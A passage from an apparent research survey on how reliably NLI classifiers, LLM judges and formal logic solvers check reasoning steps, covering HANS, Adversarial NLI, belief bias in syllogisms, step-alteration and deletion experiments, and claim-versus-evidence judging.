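| Classifier | MNLI accuracy | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed |
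|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72% | 99 / 100 / 97% | 1 / 2 / 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98 / 100 / 99% | 1 / 2 / 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96 / 96 / 93% | 2 / 6 / 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95 / 99 / 98% | 16 / 4 / 16% |

The separate figures show that BERT accepted nearly every HANS pair, although its overall accuracy works out at about 55%, which looks like guessing. It was right on only 1% of pairs in which the conclusion is one half of an "or" sentence, such as "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author". The first step of the Zelda chain contains the same mistake, going from "acclaimed or sold a million" to the conclusion that the critics acclaimed the game.

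Some HANS sentences are hard for people too. Online workers averaged 76% accuracy, while three linguists averaged 97%. The workers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so word overlap does not seem to have caused their mistakes.

Extra training data can easily remove the weakness on the test, but removing it in general is harder. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training data, BERT scored 100% on every part of HANS. When they left some sentence types out of the added pairs, including entailed passives such as "The authors were supported by the tourists", BERT rejected every one of those passives in the test. It had probably learned a new shortcut, because the only passives in the added data were ones where the conclusion did not follow.

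Language models have since improved on HANS, though the evidence is less detailed. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models before instruction tuning, the largest being Llama 3.1 405B. The best models did well on HANS when given a few worked examples in the prompt. But the paper reports only one accuracy for the whole set, so it's unclear whether the remaining errors are mostly false acceptances.

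### Items written to fool a model

HANS covers only the shortcuts its designers thought of. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, paid people to find others. Each worker received a short passage and a target label, and tried to write a conclusion that fitted the label but that a classifier would mislabel. The worker saw the classifier's probabilities immediately and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later ones. Two other people checked the label of each pair the classifier got wrong, with a third to break ties, and the pair entered the test set only if they confirmed the label.

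After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on the collected pairs and had workers try to fool it. The first round used BERT, and the second and third used groups of RoBERTa models. The third round also added news, fiction, transcripts and how-to articles to the Wikipedia passages. The later classifiers were harder to fool, with confirmed errors making up 18.3% of the pairs in the first round, 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third.

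A linguist sorted 500 of the surviving pairs from each round by the types of inference they require, often assigning more than one type to a pair. Numbers and dates mattered in 38% of the first-round pairs but only 10% of the third-round ones. Over the same rounds, the share of pairs that depended on word meaning rose from 13% to 27%, and the share that required "tricky" inferences, such as wordplay or a writer's implied meaning, rose from 22% to 27%. Outside knowledge was the most common type in every round, and its share rose from 53% to 63%.

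A low score on Adversarial NLI may partly reflect a stricter standard of entailment than the one used for some of its labels. For example, one passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch and mentions "the crowd chanting its name". The conclusion is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The stored label is entailment, but the strict answer is neutral, since a crowd can chant a name it has just invented.

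The table gives the accuracy of the 2019 classifiers. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Classifier | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa, trained on all the data | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| RoBERTa, trained on all the data, conclusion only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

BERT scores zero by design because the first-round test set contains only pairs it got wrong. The last two rows are more informative. In the third round, giving RoBERTa the premise as well as the hypothesis raised its accuracy by less than two points.

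Scores have risen since then, but the published ones come from models much weaker than the strongest. None of the models that Madaan and colleagues tested scored above 70% on the third round. Perez, Gabín and Parapar (2026), in *The ROI of Small Examples*, tested six open models with at most 30 billion parameters. Without worked examples, the models' macro-F1 ranged from 45.5 to 61.5. The best result was 66.8, from Gemma 3 27B with 24 examples.

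Some of the remaining errors may be disputes about labels. Madaan and colleagues read 40 MNLI pairs that Llama 3.1 405B had supposedly got wrong, and found some room for interpretation in all of them. The linguist who examined Adversarial NLI flagged only 3% to 4% of pairs as ambiguous or debatable, so such disputes probably explain a smaller share of the errors on that test set.

### Familiar conclusions

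If a prompted judge was never trained on NLI pairs, it can't have learned the habits of the people who wrote them. But it may still accept a conclusion because it learned that conclusion from its pretraining text. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) explains that this closely resembles the conclusion-only shortcut but comes from pretraining instead of labelled data.

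McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested whether models reach correct verdicts by using the premise or by recognizing the conclusion. They first showed each model the conclusion alone and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. They then replaced the premise with a random one about the same people, places or things. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. The conclusion is just as familiar as before, but a judge that relies on the premise should reject it.

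GPT-3.5 judged that a random premise entailed the conclusion in 41.3% of cases where it had called the conclusion true, and in 18.8% of other cases. LLaMA-65B was 1.9 times as likely to accept a conclusion if it had called it true, and PaLM-540B was 2.0 times as likely. These two models had only been pretrained, so the bias does not depend on later training. A manual check found that 9.6% of the random premises happened to entail the conclusion, so not every acceptance was a mistake. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true barely helped, lowering its rates only to 39.0% and 17.6%.

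The same reliance on memory also causes false rejections. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the same inference holds for any other exporter and product. GPT-3.5 recognized 92.3% of entailments with the original names, but only 55.3% when McKenna and colleagues substituted random but well-known names.

Dividing the pairs by whether familiarity pointed to the right label shows how much this matters for a test score. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 100, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 when familiarity pointed to the right label and 10.8 when it did not. PaLM's score fell from 79.1 to 31.5. In a smaller check, GPT-4's F1 fell from 85.1 to 67.6. A judge that accepted every pair would have scored 70.3 and 62.0 on the same two groups, so GPT-4's advantage over it shrank from 14.8 points to 5.6.

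The models also favoured conclusions with more common wording than the premise. This often gives the right answer because specific terms, such as "sprint", are rarer than the general terms they entail, such as "run". But with random premises and masked names, the three models were still 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a conclusion when its wording was more common than the premise's.

### Belief bias in syllogisms

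These models are several years old. The best recent evidence comes from syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion built from words like "all", "some" and "no". A syllogism's validity depends only on its form, so researchers can vary whether the conclusion is believable without changing the right answer. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives an example of each combination of validity and believability.

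| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. Therefore robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore whales walk. |
| Invalid | All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. Therefore mice are insects. |

The robin and whale arguments share a valid form, in which every member of a group has a property and something belongs to the group, so it has the property. Whales do not walk, but the whale argument reaches that false conclusion only because its first premise is false, and it is still valid. The rose and mouse arguments share a different form, in which two things have a property in common and the conclusion says that one belongs to the other. The mouse argument shows that this form is invalid, since its premises are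 true and its conclusion is false. Although roses are flowers, the premises of the rose argument do not establish it.

Belief bias is the tendency to judge such arguments by their conclusions, and psychologists have documented it in people since the 1980s. People often accept an invalid argument like the one about roses and reject a valid one like the one about whales.

In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) measured the same bias in ten language models, using 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 combinations of premises. The table gives accuracy for two of the models, with and without written reasoning before the verdict.

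| Syllogism | Qwen2.5-32B, verdict only | Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning | Qwen3-14B, verdict only | Qwen3-14B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, believable | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B accepted about a third of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 2% of those with unbelievable ones. The content effect measures this bias as the average of two gaps between believable and unbelievable conclusions, one for valid arguments and one for invalid arguments. Written reasoning reduced it from 35 points to about 10 in Qwen2.5-32B, and from 21 points to less than 2 in Qwen3-14B, which had been trained to reason at length. The effect fell significantly across all ten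 models.

Bertolazzi and colleagues found a likely cause of belief bias in how models represent truth and validity. They averaged a model's internal activity when it called statements true and subtracted its average activity when it called them false. Adding this difference to the model's activity while it judged an argument could change whether it called the argument valid. The corresponding difference between "valid" and "invalid" pointed in a similar direction, and belief bias was stronger in models where the two directions were more alike.

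Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and compared their accuracy on cases where logic and belief agree and cases where they conflict. Twelve of the models did worse on the conflicting cases, and the gap reached 46.9 points for the small model Llama 3.2 3B. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B were right on at least 97.5% of the conflicting cases, with gaps below two points.

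The larger gaps are poor evidence of belief bias because the test was unbalanced. Half the syllogisms used nonsense words, and the researchers counted their conclusions as unbelievable. The published totals imply that 64 of the 82 cases where logic and belief "agree" are invalid, while 58 of the 78 conflicting cases are valid. A judge that called every argument invalid would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, an apparent belief bias of 52 points.

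Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model, had an odd gap of 28.0 points, mainly because it rejected too many valid arguments. It accepted only 42.8% of valid arguments and almost no invalid ones. Those two rates alone would produce a gap of about 30 points, even if belief had no influence.

A 2026 competition for syllogism judges avoids the problem. According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), its 960 syllogisms are balanced across the four combinations. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the scoring rule, where CE is the content effect:

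score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE))

Any content effect lowers a judge's score below its accuracy, so of two equally accurate judges, the one with the smaller content effect ranks higher.

### Negation, quantifiers and monotonicity

Negation was a weakness of the older classifiers. In tests by Nie, Williams and colleagues, RoBERTa scored 91% on MNLI but 62% on a set designed to test negation, even after training on the adversarial pairs. This is consistent with the tendency of the people who wrote SNLI and MNLI to use "no" or "not" in contradictions, since a classifier that treats those words as a sign of contradiction will do well on their pairs and badly elsewhere.

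Newer evidence comes from syllogisms, which contain both negation ("no", "some are not") and quantifiers ("all", "some"). They also test simple monotonicity, which concerns when a word can be replaced with a broader or narrower one. The whale argument relies on this, because anything true of all mammals is true of any narrower group of mammals. The best models in Poddar and colleagues' test scored nearly perfectly, which shows that these models handle such inferences in short arguments. The researchers note that this may not carry over to sentences with one quantifier inside another.

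Probability words seem to be harder. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that most models tested had a fixed tendency to answer "yes" or "no", which their overall accuracy concealed. Models with this tendency failed even on uncontroversial invalid inferences. As model size increased, the tendency mostly shrank among Qwen 3 models (a rank correlation of −0.89) but grew among DeepSeek-R1 models (+0.50), which are trained to reason.

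### Whether rare items matter

One objection to all these tests is that their items seldom occur in real reasoning. Few people write sentences like "The doctor near the actor danced", and fewer would infer from it that the actor danced. Workers on Adversarial NLI were trying to fool the classifier, often over several attempts, so their success rate is weak evidence of how often it fails on ordinary text. If a shortcut gives the right label on almost every step of a normal reasoning chain, its failures on artificial sentences might not matter.

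The objection is fair for some of the HANS templates, but a checker is meant to catch wrong steps, and a shortcut is most likely to fail on those. Wrong steps in a fluent chain usually reuse words from earlier steps and reach a plausible conclusion. Such steps can make up a large share of the errors even if they are rare overall.

Suppose that 50 steps are wrong and 40 of them have believable conclusions. At its rates without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B would catch about 37 of the 50, or 74%. If only half the wrong steps had believable conclusions, it would catch 83%. A test with equal numbers of believable and unbelievable conclusions would therefore overstate the share of errors the judge catches in practice.

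Language models also often reach true conclusions through invalid arguments, as on the hardest problems in ProcessBench. Judging such a solution presents the same difficulty as judging the argument about roses.

Valid steps with false conclusions are just as common. A proof by contradiction assumes the opposite of the claim and derives something false. A step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake may also have a false conclusion. Qwen2.5-32B rejected 39% of valid arguments with false conclusions when it gave a verdict without reasoning.

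Written reasoning greatly reduces these errors in syllogisms, so the objection has more force against the strongest current judges. But removing the known shortcuts does not make a judge reliable on longer arguments. GPT-OSS-20B was right on 98.4% of the syllogisms where logic and belief conflict, but the larger gpt-oss-120b accepted most of the flawed proofs in Kong and colleagues' test.

Judges also make mistakes on items with no trick. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested language models on 180 pairs in which the premise and the conclusion were the same mathematical statement. One model got one pair wrong. It described the statements as identical but labelled the pair neutral, with the explanation that there was "no logical inference" between them.

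## Experiments that alter a step or remove a premise

HANS and the syllogism tests show that judges can take shortcuts on short, artificial arguments. Several groups have tested whether judges also miss errors in full solutions by changing one thing in a chain known to be correct and checking whether the verdict changes.

This design isolates the effect of the error. In a collection of natural mistakes, the faulty solutions may also be longer than the correct ones or answer harder problems, so a judge could score well by treating difficulty as a sign of error. An edited chain and its original have the same problem, writer and other steps, so apart from random variation, only the edit can explain a different verdict. Researchers also know where the error is without asking annotators to find it, and they can study omissions, which are hard to study in ordinary benchmarks because annotators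 label the steps that are there. However, as with the errors injected to test ReCEval, the edits may not resemble models' own mistakes.

A fair test also needs edits that should not change the verdict. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says a good judge should keep its verdict when an edit changes only the style, and change its verdict when an edit changes the correct answer. Meeting one condition does not imply meeting the other. A judge that always gives the same verdict meets the first perfectly and never meets the second, while a judge that reverses its verdict after every edit does the opposite. An equally weighted average would give both of these useless judges 50%.

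Chen and colleagues tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. They set each judge's threshold so that its verdict stayed the same after at least 90% of harmless edits. On average, the verdicts then stayed the same after 94.5% of harmless edits, but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that human annotators said should change them.

### Replacing one step

*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) applied this design to mathematics. It used 450 solutions from PRM800K, each 8 to 30 steps long (median 13), in which people had marked every step as positive. In each solution, a language model rewrote a step from the middle so that it still sounded natural but no longer followed from the steps before it. The model's instructions suggested reversing a comparison, swapping quantities, adding an unjustified assumption or applying the wrong rule. One edit changed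 "add 19x" to "subtract 19x".

In the first test, three prompted judges read the solution up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed. Mittal and Arike then repeated the test with the original step, which gave the rate of false rejections.

| Judge | Altered steps rejected | Original steps rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 82.6% |
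| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 85.7% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 caught the most altered steps but had the lowest balanced accuracy, because it also rejected almost three in ten of the original steps. Without the second run, it would have looked like the best of the three.

The test may have caused some of the false rejections. The published instructions give the judge the earlier steps but not the problem, and they define a step as following only if the earlier steps contain everything needed to derive it. A correct step that takes a number from the problem can fail this definition. DeepSeek-V3.1 may have applied the definition more strictly than the others. All three judges might reject fewer correct steps if they were also given the problem.

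The labels on the altered steps are also uncertain, because a machine wrote the edits. Part of Mittal and Arike's evidence that the edits are real errors is that all three judges caught 79.8% of them, but this uses the judges' verdicts to validate a test of the judges. One of their examples changes "5! = 120" to "4! = 24". The new equation is true, so the step is a mistake only if the solution needed 5! instead. A few of the apparent false acceptances may therefore be defensible.

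The roughly 36 altered steps that o4-mini accepted contained fewer mathematical symbols than those it rejected. They used words such as "let", "cancel" and "substitute" more often, and fractions and square roots less often. o4-mini rejected 93% to 95% of edits that changed only a number or an operator, but 81% of those that reworded the step more substantially. Only 37 edits were of the second kind, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

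The pattern likely arises because a judge can recompute an equation but must rely on meaning to decide whether a sentence about the next move is justified. When o4-mini accepted an altered step, it tended to describe the step as a natural continuation, which resembles belief bias.

### Noticing an error and locating it

In the second test, the judges read the whole solution and named the first step that did not follow, or answered that there was none.

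| Judge | Altered solutions flagged | Altered step named | Original solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |

The judges flagged about nine in ten altered solutions but identified the altered step in only 56% to 68%. In 28% of the altered solutions that o4-mini flagged, it picked a step other than the altered one. GPT-5 was also unreliable at locating errors on Hard2Verify.

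Mittal and Arike's published averages imply that when a judge named the wrong step, it was off by about five steps for o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and about four for DeepSeek-V3.1, which is a large distance in a solution with 13 steps. Mittal and Arike suggest that judges often find the right region even when they miss the exact step. They base this on the 76% to 81% of the steps named by judges that were within two steps of the altered one, but most of those were exact matches.

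The judges also tended to flag a step before the real error. Together with the high rate of false rejections, this suggests that they often rejected a correct step near the beginning. The missing problem statement may also be partly responsible for this, because the opening steps of a solution usually depend on it most. A judge that flags 40% to 55% of correct solutions will flag many altered ones for the wrong reason, so the share of altered solutions flagged overstates how many errors it found.

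Natural errors are also hard to locate because a wrong step can look acceptable given what comes before it and cause a visible contradiction only later (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*). For example, a solution might write an unknown whole number as 2k without showing that the number is even. This may look harmless until a later step rules out an odd answer. A judge that reads forwards and stops at its first objection would then blame the later step.

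Their remedy is to check whether each step follows from the earlier ones and whether it supports the next one. The second check can expose an error sooner, but it does not identify the source, because a correct step also fails it when the next step is wrong. After a failure, the method therefore searches nearby and earlier steps for the source.

In C2-Faith, Mittal and Arike changed one step and left the rest alone, so the later steps continue from the correct version and may contradict the altered one. Such a contradiction gives the judge a clue that it would not have if the later steps had built on the mistake.

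### Deleting steps

Mittal and Arike also deleted steps from the same 450 solutions and had the judges score how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. A score of 3 means most relevant steps are present, and 2 means several important ones are missing. The reference scores came from GPT-4.1, which used the same scale but could also see the original solution and a list of the deleted steps.

| Scorer | 10% of middle steps deleted | 70% of middle steps deleted |
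|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.90 | 3.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.82 | 2.95 |
| o4-mini | 3.75 | 2.91 |
| Reference (GPT-4.1 with the original) | 3.47 | 2.17 |

The 70% deletion rate applies only to the middle of the solution, so a score of about 3 is a less serious failure than it may seem. In a 13-step solution, the middle region has eight steps, of which six are deleted. Seven of the 13 steps remain, so "most of the steps are present" is just about true.

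The reference scores are not a firm standard either, since no person checked them. A model that has a list of the deletions may mark a solution down for lacking a step that no reader would miss. The comparison does show how much the list matters. GPT-4.1 gave the heavily cut solutions 2.95 when it was given only the remaining text, and 2.17 when it also had the list. The judges' rankings of the solutions also agreed poorly with the reference scores. Even at 70% deletion, where agreement was best, the highest rank correlation was 0.33.

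Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, asked four open models for a verdict instead of a score. The models read worked solutions to grade-school problems and decided whether the answer followed. Of these solutions, 150 were intact, 150 lacked a required calculation, and 150 contained an invented supporting fact. The table gives the share of each type that each judge rejected.

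| Judge | Intact | Step deleted | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The four judges accepted 78% to 99% of the solutions with a deleted step. The largest, Gemma-4-26B, rejected seven of these solutions and three of the intact ones, so deleting a step hardly changed its verdicts. It rejected 44 of the solutions with an invented fact. It was therefore more lenient towards deleted steps than towards invented facts, the opposite of what Madiraju had expected. The other three judges showed no clear difference.

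Madiraju suggests that an invented fact is easier to spot because it is on the page, whereas to notice a gap the judge must reconstruct the intended solution. That may be right, but a judge is often correct to pass a solution with a deleted step, because entailment is transitive: if the problem entails B, and B entails C, then the problem entails C. Deleting B makes the jump to C bigger but not invalid, so the final answer to a solved problem still follows as long as the judge may use the whole problem as premises. The exceptions are deleted steps that introduce something new, such as a definition or an assumption.

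An invented fact, by contrast, makes a step ungrounded and therefore unsound, so Gemma-4-26B was right to be stricter about invented facts than about deletions. Its larger failure was passing 71% of the solutions that contained an invented fact. However, the judge was asked whether the answer followed, and that question may not have prompted it to check the source of every fact.

Whether a deletion counts as an error depends on what the checker is for. A gap that any reader can fill does no harm if the aim is to filter out wrong answers, but the size of the gap matters if the aim is to certify that a text proves its conclusion. Judges need explicit instructions about how large a gap to allow, which Madiraju's judges did not have.

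The results may not apply to stronger models. The judges in Madiraju's study had at most 26 billion parameters, and the largest ran in a compressed form. The study also included no solutions with plain errors, such as wrong arithmetic, so one can't tell whether the smaller judges overlook gaps in particular or accept nearly everything. Qwen2.5-3B labeled 148 of the 150 solutions with a deleted step as "valid", which suggests that it accepts nearly everything.

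People also find omissions hard to spot. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 online workers one reasoning chain about a moral situation in a picture and asked whether it contained a factual or logical error. The workers reported an error in 69.0% of chains with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39.4% of those missing an important premise or step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of unaltered chains. Models given the same task also detected omissions less reliably than the other two errors. The wording of the question may have contributed, because a reader can notice that something is missing without calling it a factual or logical error.

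### Unstated and invented premises

A gap is more serious when the missing item is a premise. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, give an example from a set of logic puzzles in which models write proofs from numbered rules and facts. Rule 5 of one puzzle has this form:

Operational and Dispensers → Controlled

The language model QwQ-32B concluded "Controlled" from "Operational", which it had already derived, and "Dispensers", a given fact, without citing Rule 5. These two premises do not entail the conclusion, since nothing in them connects being operational and having dispensers with being controlled. Prover9, a program that checks formal proofs, rejected the step, but the language-model judges accepted it.

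Wu and colleagues conclude that the judges supplied the missing rule themselves. Judges also supplied missing arguments when they graded olympiad proofs. In this puzzle the rule existed, so the conclusion does follow from the puzzle as a whole. The verdict was wrong only because the task was to check the step against its cited premises. Filling gaps this way becomes dangerous when the missing rule is merely plausible, because a judge that relies on general knowledge will then accept an inference that neither the text nor logic supports.

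Judges can also be too strict about steps that leave out intermediate reasoning. In the same puzzle, another model had three premises: A or B is true, A rules out an infection, and B rules out an infection. It concluded in a single step that there was no infection. This is valid because at least one of A and B is true, and either is enough. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp rejected the step as a judge, but when it translated the step into logical notation, Prover9 accepted it.

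These are single cases chosen to illustrate two kinds of error, and Wu and colleagues do not report how often each occurs. Overall, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's verdicts on steps matched those of human annotators 77% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro's matched 86% of the time, even though both judges had a reference solution.

Madiraju's main experiment suggests why a model might overlook a missing premise. It tested the same four models as problem-solvers instead of judges, and each question included a premise that was not in the problem. In one version the premise was useless for the calculation, as in "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?", and a model replied that the problem gave no financial information. In the other version the premise supplied the missing number, "Given that Jones sells each of them for $3", and the same model multiplied 14 by $3 and answered $42 without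 mentioning that the price was not in the problem.

The problem supports neither premise, but the models called the question unanswerable less often when the premise was usable, by 8 to 30 percentage points depending on the model. Madiraju interprets this as a tendency to check whether there is enough information to continue, rather than whether the information has a source. This isn't clearly wrong, because a person who begins a question with "given that" is normally allowed to stipulate a fact. It becomes a problem when the unsupported premise comes from another model's reasoning and the task is to check that reasoning.

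A smaller test on Gemma-4-E2B involved an actual error. Madiraju either deleted or changed one intermediate number in a chain and had the model finish the solution. When the number came late in the chain, the model reached the right answer 97.9% of the time after a deletion but only 34.5% after a change. It pointed out the changed number in 34% of cases, although it could have checked it against the problem. The model works out a deleted number again, but it can use a wrong number without recalculating it.

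### Judges that check claims against documents

Researchers have run similar experiments on judges that decide whether a document supports a claim. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the passage fixed and changed the claim, using 198 pairs in which the passage supports one claim but not a slightly stronger one. One passage states that men "may have been" more susceptible to a historical plague, and the stronger claim is that they were. Another gives Ebola's reproduction number as around 1.5 to 2.0, and the stronger claim is that it is 2.0. Two annotators checked every pair.

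Four judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled each claim separately. When the judges were asked only whether the passage supported the claim, they failed to score the supported claim higher in 47.2% of cases. A simple count of shared words failed in 32.8%. The comparison is unfair to the judges because ties counted as failures, and the judges had only three possible scores, while word counts seldom tie.

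Failures fell to 24.5% when the judges were instructed to check whether the claim was stronger than the evidence. The rate was the same whether or not the instructions listed the kinds of overstatement in the test, so the judges were not simply matching claims to a list. The published averages imply that the judge preferred the overstated claim in only about one of the 194 remaining failures. In the others, it gave both claims the same verdict or no usable answer.

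With the ordinary instructions, the judges most easily noticed when a claim turned an association into a cause. They did worse when it removed a hedge, replaced a range with an exact number or presented dated information as current. In a related result, Chen and colleagues found that their judges changed their verdicts 12.1 percentage points more often when a claim was broadened to cover more situations than when it was made more certain about the same ones. The difference was in the same direction for all seven judges. Such an overstatement may change only a word or two and leave the sentence as fluent and relevant as before, but it is still an error under strict entailment because "may" does not entail "will".

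Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, studied missing information in the evidence. Their judges checked answers that cited internet standards, some of which newer standards had replaced. For each of 48 replacements, the researchers wrote one answer that wrongly cited the old standard and several correct answers for comparison. One of the correct answers cited the same old standard, but for a question about a date before the replacement existed.

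In a pilot study, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations, which looked as good as the leading models' results. But it also objected to 43 of the 48 comparison answers, which were correct on the date in question, because it was rejecting old standards without comparing the dates.

In the main experiment, the judges' input included the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards. In some conditions it also included a line from a record of replacements. Shah and colleagues removed half of the replacements from this record, so for 24 outdated citations the line wrongly listed the old standard as "in force". The table shows how many of these 24 each judge detected.

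| Judge | No record | "In force" | "No replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, and they passed most of the missed citations without comment. Accepting the words "in force" is reasonable if nothing suggests that the record is unreliable. The errors in the third column are harder to justify because "No replacement recorded", though true, entails that the standard is still in force only if the record is complete, and the judges had texts that suggested otherwise.

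Warning the judges that the record left out some replacements restored most of the lost catches for three of them, but it also brought back false rejections. Of 48 standards that a newer standard had updated but not replaced, GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to eight with no record, none with the incomplete record, and eight again with the warning. The warning seems to have made the judges switch from relying on the record to relying on the texts, without weighing the two against each other.

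The judges failed to report that the record and the texts disagreed partly because the reply format gave them no way to do so. When Shah and colleagues added this option, Gemini 3.1 Pro used it for 14 of the 24 citations, so it had often detected the conflict. Each of the other judges used it at most three times.

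## Learned judges compared with formal logic checkers

The main alternative to a learned judge is to translate each step into formal logic and use a solver, a program that works only with formulas, to check whether the conclusion follows. Solvers rarely make mistakes, and their results don't depend on how plausible a conclusion sounds. In the LogicGraph puzzle, for example, the solver rejected a step because it lacked a rule, an error the learned judges had missed. But a language model usually writes the formulas, and its translations are sometimes wrong.

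### From a sentence to a proof

The Zelda chain shows how this works. First-order logic represents a property as a predicate, such as Acclaimed(x) for "the critics acclaimed x". The symbol ∀ means "for all", → means "if … then", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". With z for "Legend of Zelda", the first step becomes:

- Premise: TopList(z)
- Premise: ∀x (TopList(x) → (Acclaimed(x) ∨ Sold(x)))
- Conclusion: Acclaimed(z)

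The solver adds the opposite of the conclusion, ¬Acclaimed(z), to the premises and checks for a contradiction. The second premise gives Acclaimed(z) ∨ Sold(z), so Sold(z) must be true, and no premise contradicts that. The premises could therefore be true and the conclusion false, if the game sold a million copies without acclaim. The step is invalid, and the solver can show the user this case as a counterexample.

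The second step concludes Sold(z) from Acclaimed(z) and ∀x (Acclaimed(x) → Sold(x)). Adding ¬Sold(z) to these premises produces a contradiction, so the step is valid.

A solver can also test whether a premise is grounded by trying to derive it from the text and earlier conclusions. But in classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so any premise could pass if these sources contradict each other. Here, the text says that the critics did not acclaim the game, and the first step concluded that they did. From these two claims, a solver could "prove" the invented rule that acclaimed games sell a million copies. Sadeddine and Suchanek's solver test of groundedness avoids this problem by comparing each premise with one earlier sentence at a time.

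### Solvers and judges on the same steps

Sadeddine and Suchanek built their benchmark to compare these approaches. It has 1,409 chains with 5,194 steps from four collections. ProofWriter and ProntoQA contain computer-generated sentences, such as "All red things are cold" and "Every zumpus is a numpus". FOLIO has more varied problems written by people, and EntailmentBank has science facts whose conclusions often reword the premises. ProofWriter and EntailmentBank come with correct chains, so the researchers inserted errors by negating a sentence, swapping in an irrelevant one or, in ProofWriter, deleting a premise. The language models Mixtral, LLaMa2 and LLaMa3 wrote the chains for ProntoQA and FOLIO.

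The researchers labelled the validity and groundedness of the steps themselves and agreed 98.6% of the time. Each step lists its premises, so they had little room to disagree about background knowledge.

The table shows how well each method recognized valid steps in the FOLIO chains generated by LLaMa3. Of the 606 steps, 67% are valid. Precision and recall are for valid steps. The last column shows the share of the roughly 200 invalid steps that each method wrongly accepted, calculated from the researchers' counts.

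| Method | Failed to run | Precision | Recall | Invalid steps accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge (LLaMa3) | 0% | 0.74 | 0.89 | 63% |
| NLI classifier (DeBERTa) | 0% | 0.77 | 0.62 | 38% |
| VANESSA with LLaMa3 | 5% | 0.81 | 0.64 | 31% |
| VANESSA with DeBERTa | 9% | 0.86 | 0.56 | 18% |
| LINC | 24% | 0.87 | 0.55 | 16% |
| Fully symbolic | 0% | 0.97 | 0.26 | about 1% |

In *LINC* (2023), a language model writes the formulas and a theorem prover decides whether the conclusion follows. The fully symbolic method splits sentences with hand-written patterns and treats two statements as related only if their wording is identical.

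The prompted judge and the fully symbolic method had the same balanced accuracy, about 63%, but the judge accepted most of the invalid steps, while the symbolic method rejected three-quarters of the valid ones. LINC did better, at about 70%. Steps whose formulas failed to run counted as rejected, which lowered LINC's recall. If those failures were spread evenly over valid and invalid steps, LINC accepted about 72% of the valid steps it could process.

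Wording affected the results even more than the choice of method. On ProofWriter chains with negation errors, the fully symbolic method had perfect precision and recall. On EntailmentBank, it accepted only 4% of valid steps because the conclusions use different words from the premises. LINC failed to run on 45% of the EntailmentBank steps with negation errors, and the plain NLI classifier did best there.

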